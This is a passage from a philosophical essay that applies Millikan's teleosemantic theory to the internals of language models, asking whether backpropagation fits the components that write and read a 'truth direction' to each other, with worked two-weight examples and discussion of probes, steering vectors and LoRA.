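| Attention head | Copies from the statement with the highest value | The text continues in line with that statement |
| MLP layer | Lowers confidence if the value is near 0 | The next token is harder to predict than it would otherwise seem |
| Unembedding | Favours "true" if the value is high | The text calls the statement true |

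On a conspiracy forum, the text after "The moon landings were faked" often builds on that claim and calls it true. A high value would help both the head and the unembedding predict that text, although the claim is false. In an answer key for a physics exam, or in code followed by its correct output, a high value reliably helps only when the statement is true. To decide whether the value represents truth, we would have to know which kinds of text made each component useful during training.

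If content is relative to the reader, the value could mean "truer than the other statement" for the head, "undecided" or "decided" for the MLP layer, and "the text will call this true" for the unembedding. If content is what all the readers share, it can be at most a comparison between statements, since the head doesn't depend on the level of the values. On a theory that counts only the readers for which training kept the value, the content might concern only the word "true", if favouring that word was the value's only original use. A pushmi-pullyu account could give the value one description and one directive for each of the three readers, but only if truth helps to explain the success of all three. If truth and what people accept always coincided in the relevant training texts, the content would be indeterminate between them.

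Shea gives a reason to also look at the components that write a state. He argues against Millikan that a consumer's success isn't enough to determine content, and that a state must also carry information about what it represents. On his view, if the value only tracked what the text's author accepts, it couldn't represent truth just because a component reading it would benefit from truth. Millikan's theory allows a much weaker connection between a state and what it represents, as with the overcautious vervets.

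### Which readings support belief

A belief can usually lead to many different actions, depending on what else a person believes and wants. Someone who believes it is raining might take an umbrella, stay indoors or go out to enjoy the rain. Millikan treats beliefs as more sophisticated than the bee's dance because they describe the world without directing any particular action.

The value along the truth direction would look most like a belief if the success of all three readers depended on the statement being true, and if each reader combined the value with other states for a different purpose. Among the real examples, the known-entity direction comes closest, although it concerns what the model can recall rather than whether a statement is true.

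If only the unembedding read the feature, its value would be a prediction about the word "true". If only the attention head read it, the value would rank statements to copy from, and if only the MLP layer read it, the value would be something like a measure of uncertainty. None of these is a belief that a statement is true. If the feature's content were indeterminate between truth and common acceptance, there would be slightly more support for saying the model has a belief, though we couldn't say exactly what it believed.

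Artiga argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, the main assumptions of teleosemantics imply that all representations are. Beliefs would then direct action as well as describe the world, and we would have to distinguish them from simpler representations by the variety of their uses.

To get some evidence about the three readers, researchers could place common misconceptions in texts whose writers accept them and in answer keys that correct them, then swap the value in one reader's input at a time. If a value that matched the truth gave better predictions only in the answer keys, while one that matched the writer's opinion gave better predictions in both kinds of text, the value would be a poor candidate for the model's own belief. The test should also include true statements, because Campregher and colleagues found that strengthening L10H7 made GPT-2 more accurate only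 when the statement in the prompt was false.

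## Whether backpropagation fits producers and consumers to each other

The attention head L10H7 lowers the score of a predicted word by reading a state that probably formed for the unembedding. That makes it a doubtful consumer on Millikan's theory, which requires both that the reader benefits from the state and that the component producing the state developed to suit the reader.

### The condition in full

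Millikan set out this requirement in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. Artiga, in *Signaling without Cooperation*, gives it a compact form. A state R represents a condition S if and only if:

- a producer has the function of making R when S obtains;
- a consumer has the function of bringing about some effect, and the Normal explanation of how it does so involves S;
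- the producer and the consumer have evolved together, so that the presence and proper functioning of each is a Normal condition for the other's success.

The white-browed scrubwren, a small bird, trills when a predator approaches, and other scrubwrens escape. Callers would stop calling and listeners would ignore the call if they gained nothing from each other, so an explanation of why either behaviour persists has to mention the other. Artiga requires only that each side gets some benefit from the other and that this benefit is part of why selection favoured its behaviour, so their interests need not coincide completely.

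For the truth direction, then, the weights that write the truth value must be as they are partly because an attention head used it. It isn't enough that the head came to use the value.

### One step of training

Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this fits a producer and a consumer to each other.

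Let *x* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The writer adds *ax* along the truth direction, and the reader multiplies what it receives by *b*, so the output is *abx*. The correct output is *x*, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Half the squared error is

*L* = (*abx* − *x*)²/2 = (*ab* − 1)²/2

because *x*² is 1 in both cases. The gradients are

∂*L*/∂*a* = (*ab* − 1)*b*  and  ∂*L*/∂*b* = (*ab* − 1)*a*

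The writer's gradient contains the reader's current weight, and the reader's gradient contains the writer's.

Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The output is half as large as it should be, so *ab* − 1 is −0.5, and the gradients for *a* and *b* are −0.5 and −0.25. After one step, *a* is 0.55, *b* is 1.025, and the loss falls from 0.125 to about 0.095. Further steps bring the weights to about 0.83 and 1.20, whose product is 1.

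If training had started at −0.5 and −1, it would have ended at about −0.83 and −1.20, and this model would also answer every question correctly. But a writer from one model and a reader from the other would get every question wrong, since the product of their weights is about −1 in both pairings. Neither component is defective, but each depends on a partner that uses the same sign for "true", and each has its sign because of the partner it trained with. This relationship has at least the form that Millikan requires.

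When *b* is 0, the writer's gradient is (0 − 1) × 0 = 0, so *a* stays at 0.5 while *b*, the reader's weight, rises to 0.05. On the next step the writer's gradient is small but no longer zero, and *a* rises to about 0.505. If both weights start at 0, neither ever changes, which is one reason training normally starts from small random weights.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* argues that teleosemantics explains what states mean in a system already organized to use them, but not how that organization arises. Gradient descent can partly explain how it arises, since it can build on consumers whose random weights have no function yet. But this doesn't establish at which training step a consumer acquires a function.

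### When several readers make demands

In a transformer, many components may read what one writer adds. Suppose a writer adds an amount *z* of the vector *w*, and reader *k* projects the state *h* onto *r*ₖ. Let *g*ₖ be the derivative of the loss with respect to what reader *k* receives. Leaving normalization aside,

∂*L*/∂*w* = *z* Σₖ *g*ₖ*r*ₖ  and  ∂*L*/∂*r*ₖ = *g*ₖ*h*

The write direction moves towards the read directions of components where a larger input would lower the loss, and away from those where a smaller input would. Each read direction moves along the whole state, which contains this writer's contribution *zw* and everything other writers have added.

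Suppose *z* = 1, the step size is 0.1, and two readers have *g*₁ = −0.3 and *g*₂ = 0.2, so that more input to the first or less input to the second would lower the loss. If both read along (1, 0), their gradients partly cancel and *w* changes by (0.01, 0), which slightly increases the input to both readers. If the second reads along (0, 1) instead, *w* changes by (0.03, −0.02), which increases the first reader's input and decreases the second's.

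Backpropagation therefore has to trade one reader off against another only where their read directions overlap. This overlap resembles copy suppression, in which one reader raises the score of "love" and another lowers it. The second reader affects the writer, because without it *w* would have changed by 0.03. But its influence explains why the state isn't stronger, not why the state exists. Under Millikan's condition, this only weakly supports calling the second reader a consumer.

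### Splitting trained networks

These equations describe an influence in both directions, but they don't show how much the parts of a real network come to depend on each other. In the classic experiment, described in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) trained an eight-layer image classifier on about 645,000 photographs from 500 categories. It classified 62.5 per cent of the test images correctly. They then kept the first few layers fixed, reset the later layers to random weights, and retrained those later layers on the same images.

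When only the first one or two layers were kept fixed and the later layers were retrained, the new network did as well as the original. It did worse when the first three, four, five or six layers were fixed, with the largest drops in performance at four and five. The later layers could not relearn by themselves what all the layers had learned together. When the kept layers were also allowed to change, the drop disappeared.

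Yosinski and colleagues called this fragile co-adaptation. Keeping the first six or seven layers did little harm, perhaps because the remaining one or two layers had little to relearn. They also copied layers from a network trained on 500 other categories. In that case, the damage at layers three to five came mostly from lost co-adaptation, and the damage at layers six and seven came mostly from features too specific to the old categories.

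*Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (2020) describes attempts to join the front of one network to the back of another that was trained separately. Splitting the networks early worked best, and splitting them late lowered accuracy considerably. We would expect this from the example with opposite signs if early layers tend to learn the same features in every network and later layers represent features differently in each one.

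Both experiments are old, and in image classifiers like that of Yosinski and colleagues, each layer passes information only to the next. In a transformer, the residual stream can also carry information past a layer, so layers may depend less on their immediate neighbours. The closest experiment on a language model is Dahiya and Blondin's transplant, in which a suppressing head from the end of training worked partly, but far from fully, in an earlier version of the same model. The head could use some of what the writers in that earlier version supplied, but its full effect depended on changes later in training.

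### Writing for readers at later tokens

Another way to test whether writers adapt to their readers is to block the gradient from those readers. The weights that write a state at one position affect the loss there and, through attention, at every later position, and the ordinary gradient adds these effects together. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained transformers with a gradient that omits the effects on later positions, a method they call myopic training. Later readers could still adapt to what an earlier writer produced, but the writer could not adapt to them.

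Their artificial task used sequences of random numbers. At each position the model usually had to return the current number *x*, but with probability *p* it had to return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers instead. Calculating sin(10*x*) as soon as *x* appears doesn't help at that position, but it means later positions only have to add the results. The table shows the losses of two-layer models, divided by *p*. By this measure, a model that always output 0 would have a loss of 1.26.

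| Training | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Linear probes found sin(10*x*) at the position of *x* after the first layer of the ordinary models. The probes could not have calculated it, because *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear relationship. The first layer had learned to compute a value that was useful only at other positions.

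The first column of results, where *p* is 0.01, is the most interesting for Millikan's theory because it shows that a Normal condition can be rare in a transformer too. The chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given value is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, so most stored values went unused. Training still produced writers that stored them.

Natural language gave a different result. In models the size of GPT-2, myopic training reduced performance only slightly, and Wu and colleagues concluded that these models mostly leave "breadcrumbs", features that help predict the next token and also happen to help later. In Pythia 2.8B, preparation for later tokens was no longer negligible. A breadcrumb can still have a consumer that helped to shape it, because myopic training blocks only the training signal between positions, and later layers at the same position can still influence the component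 that writes the feature. An attention head at a later position would just use the feature they had developed.

A truth value at the end of "Paris is in France" is unlikely to be a breadcrumb, since it hardly helps to predict the full stop, but it could help to predict later sentences. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) studied a one-layer transformer trained on artificial texts in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorized individual facts. Much later in training, it began to separate true from false statements along a direction, which lowered its loss on the tokens that followed.

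To estimate how large the incentive could be, suppose each of two statements is true half the time. A model with no information about the second has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, when predicting whether it will be true. If the two statements have the same truth value in 80 per cent of texts, a model can reduce this loss to 0.50 by using the truth value of the first. The reduction occurs at the second statement, and backpropagation can pass a gradient from there to the component that writes the truth value at the first statement only through some component that reads it.

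This is the best evidence so far that a truth direction can arise because other components read it. The evidence comes mainly from a model small enough to analyse completely, and in real text, a truth direction may form for other reasons. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) supports the broader idea that training produces such preparation where it helps. On one artificial task, the information in a model's states about future tokens faded steadily with distance, but much more of it persisted on a task that rewarded working out later tokens first. However, the study measured what information the states carried, which can include information that no component uses.

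### Which part learns first

Training may start slowly when a writer and reader depend on each other, because each weight's gradient is small while the other weight is small. If both weights in the example start at 0.1, with the same step size of 0.1, the output reaches only 0.09 of its target after 12 steps and takes 24 to reach half. If the reader's weight is instead fixed at 1 from the start and only the writer's weight trains, the output passes half its target in six steps.

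Induction heads are a real example of this kind of dependence, since they need the information that previous-token heads write to the residual stream. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti et al., 2023) tracks a simplified two-layer transformer as it learns this mechanism. The model learned roughly from the top down, starting with the second layer's output weights, then that layer's keys, and then the first layer's keys, which find the previous token. This order fits the equations, because the first layer gets a useful gradient only once a later component can use its output to improve predictions.

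Such studies usually compare versions of a network saved during training, so they show which part came first but not whether the later part depended on the earlier one. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) introduced a more direct method. Singh and colleagues "clamped" chosen activations, holding them at set values while the rest of the network trained. This is like fixing the reader's weight at 1 and seeing how quickly the writer learns. They identified three parts of the mechanism whose interaction made induction heads appear suddenly. They also found that every head in the second layer showed some tendency to copy in this way, though one developed it first and most strongly, so the first head to read a writer's output may not be the only one that does.

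### Whether gradient descent selects anything

All these experiments concern fit, while Millikan's functions come from selection. In *Biofunctions* she requires actual competitors that lacked the trait and did worse. Gradient descent adjusts a single network. In the example, it moves *a* from 0.5 to 0.55 without ever running a model in which *a* is 0.45. A program that imitated evolution could make one copy with *a* at 0.55 and another with *a* at 0.45, measure losses of about 0.10 and 0.15, and keep the first. Both procedures end at 0.55, but only the second produces the losing competitor that Millikan requires.

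Goldstein and Levinstein, two philosophers who argue that language models have internal representations, respond to a related objection that mutations in nature are random, while weights change directly towards lower loss. They think this difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Their reply is convincing about randomness, since a breeder who could choose which mutations occurred would still be selecting, but it doesn't address the lack of competitors in training.

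*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers the same objection and counts gradient descent as cumulative selection on the network's parameters, since each small change builds on the ones before. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) identifies better candidates for the competitors: the many patterns of weights in a large network that could reduce the error. Gradient descent strengthens some of these patterns at the expense of others.

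The two-weight model can show how such competition works. Suppose two writer–reader pairs both contribute to the output, one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the other with weights of 0.1 and 0.1. The weaker pair would eventually learn to produce the whole output if it were trained alone, but it ends up producing only about 4 per cent of it alongside the stronger pair, because the stronger pair removes the error that both were learning from.

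Weight decay adds something like the selection that maintains a trait after it has evolved. If decay removes 1 per cent of a writer's weight at each step and no component uses the writer's output, the weight halves in 69 steps. If a reader does use the output, the gradient restores what decay removes, so the weight persists because of that use.

These patterns still don't reproduce themselves, so a strict reading of Millikan's definitions might exclude them. Other teleosemantic theories are more permissive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proponents of teleosemantics usually hold that functions arise by natural selection "or by some other similar process". Landau and Keren explain that Shea relaxes many of the classical theories' evolutionary commitments and lets learning from feedback give a system functions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational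 content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's approach to language models and bases their standard of success on what training stabilized.

The more permissive view seems right here. Requiring competitors is meant to ensure that a trait is there because of its effect, rather than by luck or as a by-product of something else, and a gradient calculates exactly that effect. But a particular weight may not have changed because of the effect we have in mind, since one weight usually affects the loss in many ways.

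### One loss for every component

A scrubwren that calls and one that listens each have their own survival at stake. In a network, all the weights are trained on the same loss, so the parts that produce a feature and the parts that consume it may not seem like separate parties that could cooperate.

The same is true of an animal's organs. Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* allows the producer to be a frog's perceptual mechanism and the consumer its motor system, although both depend on the survival of the same frog. If sharing some interests is enough for a producer and a consumer to cooperate, sharing all of them should be enough too.

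The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raises a harder objection. A neuron's firing can count as a signal, as receiving one, or as sending another, depending on how we divide up the brain. Artiga replies that neuroscientists find evidence for particular divisions. For example, on one hypothesis about face perception, the occipital face area does the early processing and sends its output to the fusiform face area. Some patients with damage to the occipital face area can still recognize that something is a face, which is evidence against that order.

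The order of a transformer's layers is known, but it can be unclear which components to group together as a single producer or consumer. Suppose the writer has weight *a*, the reader has weight *b*, and another component with weight *c* follows the reader, so that the output is *abcx*. The writer's gradient is then (*abc* − 1)*bc*, which would stay the same if *b* doubled and *c* halved. Training therefore fits the writer to the combined effect of the two later components, and it fits the reader to both the writer and the component after it. This is a reason to look for co-adaptation between a writer and a circuit, even where path patching has found a single head that reads the direction.

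### What success depends on

If training does give components functions, those functions may have more to do with text than with the world. Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013, is a simple case for examining this. It learns a vector for each word, called the word's embedding. In one common version, it also learns a second vector for each word's role as a neighbour of other words. If *u* is one word's embedding and *v* is another word's neighbour vector, training raises 1/(1 + exp(−*u*·*v*)) for pairs that occur near each other and lowers it for random pairs.

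For a real pair, each step adds some of *v* to *u* and some of *u* to *v*, so the two adapt to each other just as *a* and *b* did. If a pair occurs three times as often in real text as it does among the random pairs, the loss is lowest when *u*·*v* is ln 3, which makes the expression 0.75. This explanation of success uses only which words occur together.

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory to an algorithm that produces such embeddings and reaches a matching conclusion. He argues that the embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. He distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. He also argues that embeddings are iconic in Millikan's sense, because transforming one embedding into another corresponds to a transformation of what they represent. Umeå University's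 announcement of a talk on the project presents Word2Vec as a first step towards other networks, with attention heads and fine-tuning left aside.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, extends a similar conclusion to large language models. It argues that these models have trouble meeting the requirement of a selection history, and that features formed in pre-training represent statistics about what occurs together in text. Fine-tuning then redirects those features towards what people believe, as expressed in their writing and ratings. On this view, a truth direction in a chatbot would at best represent what people think is true.

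Goldstein and Levinstein think that representing the world may be a means of predicting text. For instance, a model would be better at continuing a physics textbook if it represented some of the physics. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on fine-tuning. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, its success depends on how the world is, so states that carry information about the world persist. They make the same claim about text prediction only tentatively, and mainly for formal domains such as board games.

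The Othello example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* shows both the appeal and the limit of this argument. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the game. Probes predicted from its internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and changing those states changed which moves the model predicted. To explain why the states helped, we have to mention the board. But the list of moves completely determines the board, so the example can't separate success that depends on the text from success that depends on something outside it, such as whether Paris is in France.

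Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that fine-tuning doesn't help either, because the raters supply the connection to the world and the model only inherits it. An extension of the two-weight example suggests that this depends on whether the raters make mistakes. Suppose a model outputs *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*y*, where *x* represents the truth and *y* represents what the raters believe, and training rewards it for matching the raters. If they are right about every training question, *x* and *y* are always equal, and weights that start out equal both end at 0.5. On a new misconception, where *x* is −1 and *y* is 1, the model then outputs 0. If the raters are sometimes wrong during training, *a*₁ falls to 0 and *a*₂ rises to 1.

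Training on fallible ratings favours a state that represents what humans believe, as the ICML paper argues. If developers check the answers against the facts instead, cases where raters would be mistaken would push the weights towards representing the facts, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires. If belief and fact never differ, training doesn't determine which of the two the state represents. The lack of cases that would distinguish them then matters more than the missing connection to the world that Cojocariu describes.

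### Functions from designers and users

Some philosophers would base a model's functions on the people who make and use it instead of on its training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that a system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's function is then whatever it does that contributes to the system's function. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text.

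Hurshman objected in 2024 that engineers can't give functions to components they know nothing about. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contributed to that by forming plates, so forming plates was the minerals' function.

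The proposal suits interpretability researchers, who mostly want to explain how a model does its current job. It also allows for error, since a component that stops making its contribution is malfunctioning. But it makes co-adaptation irrelevant. A network that a random number generator produced by chance would contain consumers as soon as a company started using it. And if one customer used a model to answer questions while another used it to write conspiracy fiction, the same truth direction could have different functions at the same time.

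Deployment functions are therefore a poor substitute for Millikan's functions, though they may be a useful addition. They describe what people want a component to do. To explain why the components that write and read a truth direction work together, a researcher still has to look at how they came to fit each other.

### By-products and mimics

Training also leaves behind structure that no later component uses. In the ordinary models that Wu and colleagues trained on sines, the model needed only a sum, but many of the original numbers were still present in the last state before the output. A probe could find them there, although the unembedding did not use them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that a probe for Othello might learn the rules during its own training and work out the board from a record of the moves, even if the model did not represent the board.

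Even when a component reads a state, the gradient from that component may not have helped to form it. A version of myopic training could test this for a truth direction by blocking the gradient from a chosen reader back to the writers while letting the reader itself learn normally. If an equally good truth direction still formed, that reader was not needed to produce it. If none formed, or if the value came to track something else, the reader helps to shape the direction in normal training.

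If representation didn't require cooperation, it would matter less whether a state was a by-product. Kim Sterelny and Ulrich Stegmann have used cases of mimicry to argue that representation doesn't require it. Females of the firefly *Photuris versicolor* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The false flash seems to mean that a willing female is nearby, since this would explain why the males approach. But predator and prey don't cooperate, and selection didn't favour the predator's flash for occurring when a willing *Photinus* female was present.

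Artiga defends the cooperation requirement against this argument, but he acknowledges in a footnote that one could drop both the requirement and the producer's function and keep only the consumer's function. The resulting theory would still be close to Millikan's, because the content would still be the condition that explains the consumer's success.

This weaker theory would count many more readers in a transformer as consumers. L10H7 would qualify if training kept its weights because they helped when copied words were too probable, even if it did not influence the heads that do the copying. But the theory would no longer distinguish a state that components make for a reader from any other regularity the reader has learned to exploit. Smoke, clouds and a predator's footprints would also count as representations for any animal that had evolved to respond to them.

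### Training only one side

Researchers often add something to a finished network and train only the addition. The table compares four cases by what can adapt to what.

| Case | What training changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a frozen network | A new reader | The writers |
| Steering vector | A new contribution to the state | The readers |
| Adapter | A new reader and writer, together | The original components |
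| Fine-tuning of all weights | Writers and readers | Nothing |

A probe adapts to the writers without affecting them. In the two-weight example, a probe on the finished writer would learn about the same weight as the model's own reader, 1.20, since 0.83 × 1.20 is about 1, and it would be equally accurate. But the writer's weight is 0.83 because of the original reader, and it would be the same without the probe. Training the whole model to keep the probe accurate would bring the probe's weights into the writer's gradient, and the two could then begin to co-adapt.

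A steering vector is the reverse case. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained set off responses that the model had developed for other signals, so their success doesn't show that they copy a state the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) found that adding a perturbation at right angles to a steering vector left its effect nearly the same, so behaviour alone can't identify one vector as the right one.

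Adapters are a less clear case. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves the original weight matrices fixed and adds the product of two much smaller ones, *BA*. The matrix *A* reads the layer's input and *B* writes the result. Training usually starts with *B* at zero and *A* at random values, so *A* gets no gradient on the first step, just like the writer whose reader had a weight of 0. *A* and *B* then adapt to each other. They also adapt to the components around them, *A* to earlier writers and *B* to later readers, but those components stay fixed.

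Even *A* and *B* may be only slightly fitted to each other. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that generalize surprisingly far from what they learned in fine-tuning. In many cases, LoRA had essentially added a constant vector that steered the model towards a general concept, and a steering vector trained from scratch had the same effect. A constant vector can't distinguish true statements from false ones. In these cases, although *A* and *B* were trained together, *B*'s output didn't have to depend on any information about the text from *A*.
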